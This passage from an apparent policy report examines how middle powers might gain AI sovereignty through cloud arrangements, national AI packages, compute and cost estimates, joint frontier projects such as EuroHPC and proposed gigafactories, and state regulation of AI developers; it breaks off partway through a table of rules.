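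A local company can also run a cloud service using American technology. In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and French telecoms and IT companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. If an American court ordered Google to produce the files of a French hospital that uses S3NS, Google could reply that it did not have them. This protects the files better than the Frankfurt data centre discussed earlier, which Microsoft owned and ran. But S3NS still needs Google's software updates. If the American government stopped those updates, S3NS could keep the hospital's service running for a while, but security flaws would accumulate.

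Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between these arrangements. It is physically separate from the rest of Amazon's network, and only EU residents operate it, so it might keep running through a fault or dispute elsewhere. But Amazon is its sole owner, through German subsidiaries, and an American court could rule that the parent company controls the data its subsidiaries hold. Stanford HAI therefore considers the cloud's legal protection narrower than that of the French companies.

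Disconnected clouds give the customer the most control. Local staff with security clearances run the provider's software in a secure building with no link to the provider's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main buyers. An American order would not immediately stop such a system, although Stanford HAI questions how disconnected some of them are. Disconnected clouds cost more to run and, without a connection, someone has to bring in every update by hand.

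European rules are starting to reflect these differences. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI sovereignty are you buying* describes the four levels of sovereignty for cloud providers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets stricter requirements on European ownership and location for more sensitive work. Grading by sensitivity makes sense because a witness list needs more protection than a school timetable.

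### What the buyer of a national package gets

American companies also sell governments more complete packages, and the White House encourages foreign governments to adopt American technology at every layer. What a buyer controls afterwards depends heavily on which company it chooses.

OpenAI offers partner countries access to its models but not the weights, so they cannot inspect a model, retrain it independently or keep it if the partnership ends. By June 2026 Stanford HAI had found 18 partnerships under the "OpenAI for Countries" programme. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six were only about education. A partner can have ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and in some cases run on computers inside the country. Iceland contributed language data in return for access. Stargate data centres will probably run only OpenAI's models, so a host that wanted to change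 developer might also have to find other computers.

The programme also ties partners to Washington, because OpenAI runs it in coordination with the US government. But commercial decisions can be just as disruptive. OpenAI itself chose to shelve its Stargate project in Britain, and Britain could not make it continue.

Nvidia sells the hardware itself. Stanford HAI found "AI factories" that Nvidia had led or supported in 25 countries, often inside the data centres of a national telecoms company. The pitch is that a domestic company operates the system, which keeps the data beyond the reach of foreign authorities. The claim about data is largely right, and the owner can run any model. These projects have also given some local developers their first access to AI chips. But switching later to chips from AMD or Intel means rewriting a lot of code, and Nvidia cannot promise delivery when the US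 government has to approve the sale. American export controls caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

A ministry that installs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines depends on the developer only for new versions. But the model still needs powerful chips, so a country may run Chinese weights on hardware that needs American approval. Buying from both superpowers spreads the risk only if each part keeps working after a supplier stops selling to the country, as a downloaded model and an installed chip both do for a few years.

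American developers could also install closed models on a customer's own machines. In November BIS removed one possible legal obstacle by deleting an export category for model weights that it had never enforced. But a developer that hands over its weights loses control over who copies them, and the US government could still require it to get a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June.

The table shows who usually holds each power when a middle power hosts a data centre with Nvidia chips.

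| Layer | Who can stop it at once | Who can inspect or change it | Who can refuse the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and electricity | Host state | Host state | Host state |
| Installed chips | Data centre operator | Operator, within American limits on use | Nvidia and the US government |
| Chip software | Data centre operator | Mainly Nvidia | Nvidia and the US government |
| Cloud run by an American company | The company, or the US government through it | The company; host regulators in part | The company and the US government |
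| Cloud run by a local company on American software | Local company | Local company for data, American company for software | American company and the US government |
| Closed model from a foreign developer | Developer or its host state | Developer | Developer or its host state |
| Open-weight model on local machines | Local operator | Local operator | Developer or its host state |

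## Can one country afford to keep up with the most advanced models?

A foreign supplier's power to withhold its next model matters less to a country that can build one as good. To do so, the country must buy chips, pay for training and hire researchers, then do it all again for the next generation. China is the only country that comes close to matching the United States, and it does so with far less computing power.

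### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, maintains the dataset behind the most widely quoted national shares of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers, with about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity as of March 2025 because companies report their systems unevenly, but the researchers think the shares are broadly representative.

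The list is much less reliable for totals. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) used Epoch AI's data on these systems to put the total for the whole United States at about 1.08 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.74 million two months later.

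In October 2026 Epoch AI published a newer count that tracks chips instead of supercomputers. Almost every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where most of them end up. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share was 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, and reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number but relies more on slower ones, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

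China's figure is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude.

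That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world. Abecassis and colleagues put the EU's share of capacity at 5%, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about the same share for Europe in 2031. ABP Live, an Indian news site, puts India's share at 1.6%. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

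### What a frontier model costs

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected the cost of the leading training run and of the leading cluster, the group of linked machines used for such runs.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

The training figures start from an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok 4 model and grow 2.4-fold a year, in line with the trend from 2016 to 2024. They include electricity and the part of the hardware's value that the training run uses up, but not salaries. The cluster figures are the full purchase price of the machines and grow 1.9-fold a year.

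So far the projection for training runs looks too high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, which looks even further off. But outsiders have to estimate these costs, often from little information, so the database may be missing a more expensive run.

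The projection for clusters looks too low. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, cost $7 billion, already more than the $5.7 billion projected for 2026. If that cost grew 1.9-fold a year, it would reach about $48 billion in 2028. If the trend continues, the leading cluster in 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

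Total spending by the largest companies is even greater. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five American companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major companies. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, called "gigafactories". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that up to €10 billion of public money should attract at least €20 billion from private investors. The combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, less than 5% of what the five American companies were projected to spend in 2026 alone.

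However, that comparison makes the task look harder than it is. The American companies are building data centres to serve customers worldwide, while a government that wanted a frontier model for its own country would have far fewer users.

### The cost per person

The more people share the one-off cost of training, the less each of them pays. If F is that cost, N the number of people who share it, and c the cost of inference for one person, then each person's share is

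F/N + c.

Serving one person costs about the same in a small country as in a large one, so only the training cost per person falls as the population grows. The $6.6 billion training run projected for 2028 would cost $660 each in a country of 10 million people. A group of 500 million people would pay $13.20 each for the same model.

A rich country could afford $660 per person once, but a single training run would not keep it at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and basic research. At the same ratio, a country doing $6.6 billion training runs would need to spend about $66 billion on computing for research and development, though one company's spending in one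 year is weak evidence for the ratio. The country would also have to pay salaries. In an older study, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model.

OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Some of that computing will serve customers, as about half did in 2025. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a government-backed attempt to reach the frontier would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Leicht warns that the numbers could be far off but is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

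| What people would pay for | 10 million people | 80 million people | 500 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run in 2028 ($6.6bn) | $660 | $82.50 | $13.20 |
| OpenAI's computing for 2026 ($50bn) | $5,000 | $625 | $100 |
| One year of Leicht's project ($125bn) | $12,500 | $1,563 | $250 |

Leicht's project would take about 2.5% of Germany's roughly $5 trillion annual output, a share similar to what many countries spend on their armed forces. It would take more than 6% of South Korea's output, because that economy is well under half the size of Germany's. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy. That seems overstated for Germany or Japan but about right for nearly all other middle powers.

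The spending also couldn't stop after four years. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a country that bought 1% of the total and then stopped would have 0.3% a year later. The leading developers' growth might slow, though. Epoch AI points out that they still use only part of the world's AI computing power, which lets them expand faster than the total. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as factories make new chips, which would make it easier for a country to catch up.

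### Researchers

Money and chips do not guarantee a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory was using about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Yet Abecassis and colleagues describe the company as struggling to reach the frontier, partly because it has too few leading researchers.

They are optimistic that other countries could attract such people, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The team took the 100 most-cited people who list machine learning as a subject on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Meeting either condition is enough, so an Indian who moved to California 20 years ago and an American professor in Toronto would both count towards the 87. The figure doesn't show how many of the 100 work outside the United States and China, let alone how many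 would move. Citations also build up over a career, so the list probably favours senior academics over the younger engineers who know how to keep a huge training run going.

Counting researchers by where they work gives a different picture. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) cites a count by The Economist, based on papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which China and the United States are well ahead. Both counts can be right, because many countries produce excellent researchers who then go to work elsewhere.

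Governments usually try to reverse this with visas and pay. Returning citizens don't need a visa, though a special visa could bring in their foreign colleagues. Pay should matter more, and it costs little compared with computing. Hiring 500 researchers at $3 million a year each would cost $1.5 billion a year, just over 1% of the annual cost of Leicht's project. The salaries would be hard to defend to voters, but they are not what makes the frontier unaffordable.

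Researchers also need computing power. Someone who leaves OpenAI for a national laboratory with 10,000 chips, the number South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, can no longer run most of the experiments that made the old job interesting. Abecassis and colleagues think a public mission and a commitment to safety would partly make up for this, and for some people they surely would. Leicht doubts that top researchers would join the existing companies outside the superpowers, because many see those companies as having already failed. On either view, a government that recruits researchers before it has secured the chips is likely to lose them.

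### Following a few months behind

If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a developer that learns this from others can build a similar model for much less. China is the best test of this. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated the United States' lead over China at about 6.5 months. The institute calculated that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would put China about 13 months behind, and that distillation of American models closes about half of that gap.

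Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so 6.5 months is a reasonable guide to how far behind a country would be if it downloaded a model instead of training one. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag of open models in 2025 at three months for certain capabilities and more than six months overall.

The gap matters more for some tasks than for others. On Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model only about 56% of the time. But American and British officials jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, and found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

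Countries that stay behind the frontier also gain from falling prices. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On that trend, a service that costs a ministry $10 million a year to run today would cost about $770,000 next year at the same quality. The trend doesn't make the frontier cheaper, because the leading developers put their savings into more ambitious models. A country that insists on the best models therefore pays more each year, while one content with last year's quality pays less. Model size also matters less than it did. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks.

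The danger is that developers will stop releasing open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to press for this once open-weight models become about as dangerous as the most restricted closed ones. Chinese developers might also decide that they can't afford to give their work away. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some licences already limit what a state can do with released models, and Meta's Llama licence prohibits most military uses.

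American policy could weaken the free models without stopping their release. If American developers managed to prevent distillation, the lag would double to about 13 months, by the Institute for Progress's numbers. Tighter controls on smuggled and rented chips would slow Chinese developers further. A government in Delhi or Madrid that uses Chinese open weights to depend less on the United States is therefore still exposed to American decisions about future versions, but not about the ones it already has.

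If releases ended altogether, a country with a model 6.5 months behind the frontier would be 18.5 months behind a year later. It could reduce that gap somewhat by training its copy further, so even a government that intends to follow rather than compete has a good reason to employ a few people who can train models.

### Does a country need the frontier?

Some tasks have a fixed standard, such as translating a tax form, summarising a planning application or finding the right paragraph in a statute. Once a cheap model meets that standard, a better one adds little, so a lag of six months hardly matters. In cyber defence the standard keeps rising, because the defender has to find flaws before an attacker with a newer model does. The same lag could give an attacker six months' advantage over a bank. Military intelligence is similar, and so perhaps are industries in which companies race to discover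 the same drug or material.

Some people think the second kind of task will come to dominate. Leicht sets out the argument that if the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on, then a country needs its own frontier system at almost any price. He says that people dispute the premises but not the logic. He counts himself among the sceptics, but thinks the evidence for both premises is growing. Abecassis and colleagues add that high fixed costs and low serving costs push the market towards a few winners, which can spend their profits on the next model.

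Most countries mainly buy AI, and buyers gain when second-best models are cheap or free. This weakens one of Leicht's examples. xAI, which trails the leaders, now rents some of its computing power to Anthropic, and Leicht takes this as a sign that there is no business in being second-best, which may be true for sellers.

Brookings argues that cheap Chinese open-weight models weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model, and that middle powers should concentrate on using AI in factories, robots, hospitals and power grids. Their companies have data from these settings that nobody can download, and customers may care more about who controls a system than about a few points on a benchmark. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is building models for robots and industry and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newest chips. For countries short of water and reliable electricity,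 *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* recommends small language models rather than training frontier models.

Prioritising the use of AI can also be expensive. According to Brookings, a credible joint effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, nearly as much as the attempt at the frontier that Leicht describes. But a government can spend that money in stages, and a hospital system that works is worth having even if the larger plan fails. Second place at the frontier would be worth much less if the pessimists are right about the market.

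The two sides differ most over whether a lead compounds. If AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors, whoever has the best one will improve fastest, and a gap of six months could become impossible to close. The estimates so far, of three to six months or more in 2025 and 6.5 months in 2026, don't clearly show the lag growing, but they measure slightly different things. They also measure the lag in time, and if progress speeds up, followers can stay six months behind while the gap in ability widens. A better warning sign would be growth in the number of useful tasks that the newest closed models can do and the best open ones cannot, which already include cyber security tasks.

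## Can several countries build frontier AI together?

Training a model costs the same however many countries share it, so middle powers could afford far more together than any could alone. In November 2025, Abecassis and 28 colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, proposed such a partnership in their Blueprint. Middle powers would train frontier models jointly and use them separately.

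### Dependency or weakness

The case for building frontier AI together starts from the problems with both adopting and avoiding American or Chinese systems. A country that adopts them becomes dependent on the host state, which can then copy its data, restrict its access, withhold the best capabilities or demand worse terms of trade. If it avoids them, it falls behind in industry, science and war as others use them. Abecassis and colleagues worry especially about public services, because citizens can't opt out of the tax office the way a company can change supplier.

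They compare four ways out, summarised here.

| Strategy | Close to the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Partly; suppliers can restrict access | No | Yes at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open-weight models | No; more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back national champions | Partly; efforts are fragmented | Partly | No; countries duplicate each other's work |
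| Join a multinational partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes, by sharing costs |

The comparison unfairly favours the partnership because it gives the partnership full marks for how it is supposed to work, but scores the other three strategies on how they have worked so far. It also assumes that a country needs frontier AI, though many public services don't need it.

Members would pool researchers, data and computing power for training. Most training text is already public, so the useful data to share is the expensive kind that experts label by hand. Each country would still pay for its own inference.

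The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has members, so that enough good people work in the same place. Governments would oversee appointed leaders, who could act without government approval for every decision. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models might depend on how much they put in. Abecassis and colleagues assume for illustration that the models would be licensed, but they leave the founders to decide whether to license them, serve them from a central body or publish the weights. They also leave open how members would vote.

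### Would the pooled chips be enough?

Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned computers would probably be enough to build frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would probably take much more investment. By their count, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States.

At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the $480 million estimated for training Grok 4 would buy 240 million hours, which 79,000 chips could supply in about four months. But final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and at that ratio one generation of models would occupy every chip for three and a half years. The $6.6 billion run projected for 2028 would take nearly five years at the same price, not counting experiments. It would take even longer if computing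 gets cheaper, because the same money would buy more chip-hours.

The count is too low, however, because it leaves out possible members such as South Korea and Spain, and because its dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the dataset missed the same share in every country, the six would have had roughly 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, and the three and a half years would shrink to between four and eight months. But governments can pool only what they own or can rent, and much of the missing capacity belongs to private companies, some of them American, that already have customers for it.

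The machines are also in different places. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. This would let countries cooperate without sending their data abroad, though Abecassis and colleagues accept that machines in one place still perform somewhat better.

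They also note that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht replies that the low figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments. The same omission made four months look sufficient above. A pool could plausibly produce one model near the 2025 frontier, but to keep up as the frontier advances, members would have to keep buying chips about as fast as the leaders do.

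### An all-out effort or a narrower one

Leicht concludes that countries should build frontier AI together at full scale or not at all. After chips and data centres, the largest item in the $500 billion budget is $80 billion to maintain support among voters and industries, through measures such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. Staff would cost about $65 billion. Another $25 billion would buy existing companies, probably including Mistral, and a similar sum would pay for rented and requisitioned computers until the new ones were ready.

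Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia, because Britain, Japan and South Korea may rely too heavily on American security guarantees to stay committed. A small group of founders would run the project like a private company. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the project, but would have no role in the technical work. Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch if things went well.

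Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that fell short would have some value, because it would leave behind trained people, datasets and data centres. Leicht counters that if the United States withholds its best models, a second-rate one won't make up for them, and if it doesn't, importing them is cheaper than building one.

That argument omits an intermediate case, in which access usually works but sometimes fails, and good open-weight models stop appearing. A shared model a year behind would then keep ministries and hospitals running, though it wouldn't help much against a hacker with a newer one. Leicht accepts that such models have some uses but thinks ordinary economic policy should support them, without a grand project. Leicht intends the essay to be read either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd, and doesn't expect governments to try it.

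In September 2026, Brookings proposed a narrower plan in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways, telecommunications and defence, starting with a joint project around Japan's Noetra. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so competing with it on price would fail. But a grid operator may refuse a Chinese controller at any price, which gives a trusted supplier a market.

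Governments would create much of the demand. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Brookings wants them to commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories, for which Japanese and Korean suppliers could compete. World trade rules limit such preferences but include security exceptions. Members would get access in proportion to what they contribute, and large spending decisions would need a supermajority, so that no country could dominate or block the others.

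This plan suits the three partners' strengths, but it wouldn't have given anyone a substitute for Mythos 5 in June. Funding is also a problem. Brookings expects the most plausible European and national funds to provide only tens of billions of the several hundred billion dollars required.

### What countries already share

EuroHPC is the nearest thing to a common pool of computing power. The EU and partner countries set it up in 2018 to buy supercomputers together. Its budget, according to Clubic, is €8.2 billion, less than a fifth of what OpenAI committed to computing for 2026 alone. Canada became the 39th participating state in October 2026. Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on Jupiter, a German machine with 24,000 AI chips, and BetaKit reports that Ottawa is open to adding its planned public supercomputer to the pool.

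Under statutes the EU adopted in 2021, it holds half the votes on EuroHPC's board. The 39 participating states split the other half equally on general matters, so each has about 1.3% of the total, except on questions where only EU members vote. Decisions about a particular supercomputer need 75% of the votes, and states share their half in proportion to what each paid for the machine. A country that paid more than half of the states' contribution can therefore block a decision about it. EuroHPC divides computing time among many separate research projects and has no common model to train.

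EuroHPC is also choosing who will build the EU's gigafactories. The plan is for four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is at least 600,000 chips in total. If each did 2.5 times the work of an H100, roughly what Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do, the seven sites together would have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a little less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips would raise the figure.

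Much of this capacity may never be built. Most of the €30 billion has to come from private investors. The EU could contribute up to €5 billion, but only about €1 billion is firm because the larger second phase depends on a 2028–2034 budget that politicians haven't agreed. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites bidders who doubt that enough companies want to rent chips for training. It also reports that the rules reserve half the capacity for inference.

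The timetable has slipped too. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. EuroHPC JU (2026) then gave bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027, because some states hadn't finished their budget procedures. Bidders for the larger sites have until 30 December, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, which also reports that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have reportedly left one German bid. The first sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

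Canada and Germany have instead worked through a company. In April 2026 Cohere, a Toronto developer, agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe* reports that Cohere's shareholders were to keep about 90% of the combined company. The German retailer Schwarz Group is investing $600 million and hosting Cohere's systems on its cloud. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Germany's government plans to be a major customer.

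In October Canada said it would invest up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere. The conditions include at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and a Canadian headquarters, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. The government hasn't disclosed the size of its stake. At the $36 billion valuation given in HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, the full investment would buy about 4%. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says the investment provides "a seat at the table", but a stake that small wouldn't by itself give the government control of the company. Cohere specialises in smaller models for businesses and isn't trying to build frontier AI. Aleph Alpha had already stopped developing large language models.

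| Arrangement | Shared machines | Shared ownership | Shared decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Yes, by application | Partly; members pay jointly for each machine | Yes, through weighted votes |
| Gigafactories | Partly; public buyers share computing time | Within each consortium | On selection and purchases; consortia run the sites |
| Cohere–Aleph Alpha | No public pool | Canadian and German investors, including Canada's government | Through the company, not between governments |

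### What Airbus and CERN pooled

Supporters of joint AI often point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and to Airbus. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953 to build machines that none of them could afford alone. Richer members pay more, but each member has one vote on the council, and most decisions need only a simple majority. The accelerators are in one place, while universities in the member states build many of the detector parts. CERN's Proton Synchrotron started up in 1959, five years after the convention took effect. The Large Hadron Collider was approved in 1994 and had its first beam 14 years later.

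CERN shows that countries will pay for a laboratory in another country if their own scientists can use it. But its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so members have had few secrets or profits to fight over. A frontier AI project would give them plenty of both. CERN also never had to keep up with private companies that could outspend all its members.

France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to develop the airliner that became the Airbus A300. Britain's government pulled out in 1969, though the British manufacturer Hawker Siddeley stayed on to build the wings. French and German manufacturers set up Airbus Industrie in 1970 and took half each, so neither could outvote the other. German factories made much of the fuselage, and French ones made the cockpit section and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse. Governments lent development money that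 the manufacturers would repay from sales. The A300 entered service in 1974, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time.

Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and pilot projects without producing a competitor to the American companies. Gaia-X was an association with little capital and no single product, whereas Airbus was a company with its own finances, responsibility for delivering a product, and binding orders from customers.

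The A300 also used American engines, made by General Electric. Airbus became a serious rival to Boeing while buying the hardest component to build from the United States, which is encouraging for a project that would run on Nvidia's chips. But General Electric wanted the sale, and the US government had less reason to fear a European airliner than it might have to fear a European model that could hack as well as Mythos 5.

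Airbus can build wings and fuselages in separate factories and bolt them together, but a country cannot train its own piece of a neural network and attach it at the end. Countries can divide up the data, the testing and the adaptation to local languages, but one team needs to be in charge of the training run. The timescale is a bigger difficulty. Airbus could take seven years to bring out its first product because an airliner can sell for decades, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within months.

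### Siting, secrecy and speed

A partnership with fewer sites than members has to persuade some members to pay for a data centre abroad. The gigafactory rules show how reluctant governments are to do this. A country owes nothing if the programme selects no site there, and EuroHPC JU describes support for sites elsewhere as optional. Partners could instead spread the hardware across several countries. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports a bid that would connect sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This gives more countries a share but makes a single large training run harder. Concentrating the training and spreading the inference would probably work better, since each member needs inference at home.

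Giving each member its own copy of the model makes the weights harder to protect, because a thief can target the least secure site. Serving everyone from one well-guarded site reduces this risk, but members then depend on the host state, much as they now depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues argue that partners with different interests would find it harder to agree on cutting anyone off. That protects members only if the host can't cut them off alone, so a partnership might keep two or three secure sites under different governments and accept somewhat more risk of theft.

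All three proposals recognise the danger of slow decisions and would leave technical choices to specialists. Delegation doesn't help when the delay is in a national parliament, as with the gigafactory budgets. Members can also leave. EuroHPC's 2021 statutes let a member quit on six months' notice, although the member must still meet commitments the organisation has already made. Leicht expects the United States to tempt members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls, and so wants members to hand over most of their contribution at the start, with no right to take it back. Parliaments would find that hard to accept, but a four-year project can't rely on funding that might be withdrawn after an election.

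Every version depends on American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this, and the European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Leicht would respond to an American chip embargo by embargoing what American chip supply depends on, such as ASML's machines. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet. It might also work too slowly, because chip factories could keep running their existing machines for a while, whereas a project trying to catch up constantly needs new chips.

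Brookings advises against such threats because they invite confrontation. It recommends stockpiling chips and buying from more suppliers instead, but still expects American pressure. In a draft letter reported in August, the State Department would tell countries in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea, that they can't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. The draft doesn't name China, so it could be read to cover a project among allies.

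A successful partnership might also make AI more dangerous. In some formal models of technology races, adding a competitor leads all the competitors to take more risks. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public project needn't chase profits or market share, and that its commitment to safety would attract researchers, so rivals would have to be more careful to win them back. Some researchers do choose employers for their commitment to safety. But a government that has spent tens of billions to escape dependence will want results, and a partnership that paused for safety while others did not would fall behind.

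A partnership between countries would add more to the AI race the closer it came to matching American companies. If it stayed a year behind, they would have little reason to hurry, but if it caught up, as Leicht wants, it could put them under real pressure. The Brookings plan largely avoids this problem, because a better controller for a power grid doesn't threaten anyone's lead in general-purpose models.

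## Which governments can bind the companies that build frontier models?

Someone has to set and enforce safety rules for whoever builds a frontier model, whether that is a private company or a partnership of governments. Developers have offices, bank accounts and staff in particular countries, which gives states power over them that no other institution has. Few states have tried to use that power, and fewer could make a developer change how it trains a model.

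### The case for the state

A state can enforce a rule against a company that would rather ignore it. Its police can search an office with a warrant, and its courts can seize money to pay a fine or jail an executive who lies to investigators. Taxes pay for inspectors, so they don't need the industry's goodwill. International bodies mostly depend on their members for these powers. Even the EU, which can fine companies directly, relies on national courts to collect the money if a company won't pay. But a state's powers weaken quickly beyond its borders. A judge in Nairobi can stop a Kenyan hospital from using a chatbot but can't order a search in San Francisco.

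States also control the land under data centres. Most software is easy to move, but a government can find, inspect and disconnect a data centre. However, governments compete to host data centres, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can build its next one in another.

Voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but they don't elect the staff of an international agency. The American midterm elections of November 2026 offer some support for this argument. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing against the Republicans. Four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. But an election decides many things at once, and the president, who opposes binding rules, stays in office until January 2029, while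 people in other countries who use American models had no vote.

Separate states can also live by different values. The United States protects speech that many other countries restrict, and The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that a multinational regime could import foreign limits on what AI systems may say. This is a good reason to let each country set its own rules about speech, but a much weaker reason to let each set its own rules about biological weapons, since hardly any society wants its neighbours' chatbots to help make them. States can learn from each other's experiments too, though an experiment with a dangerous model may harm people who never agreed to it.

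The last argument is about tyranny. Kant warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world government would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. If one state governs AI badly, people elsewhere can criticise it, copy a state that does better or take in those who leave, but a world authority would have no such rivals. But a world of many states can also concentrate power. Most frontier developers answer to one government, and the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, points out that officials who approve models before release can extract concessions from the companies. Those concessions may serve the public at first, but later governments could use the same power to restrict speech. Dividing authority among states protects against this only if several of them can bind the developers.

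### The rules in force

Several existing laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, Switzerland's largest Apertus model took about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's threshold for its stricter duties and about a sixteenth of California's threshold, so these laws mostly do not apply to national models like Apertus.

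| Rules | Who has to comply | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, June 2026 | Nobody | None; developers may offer early access | None |
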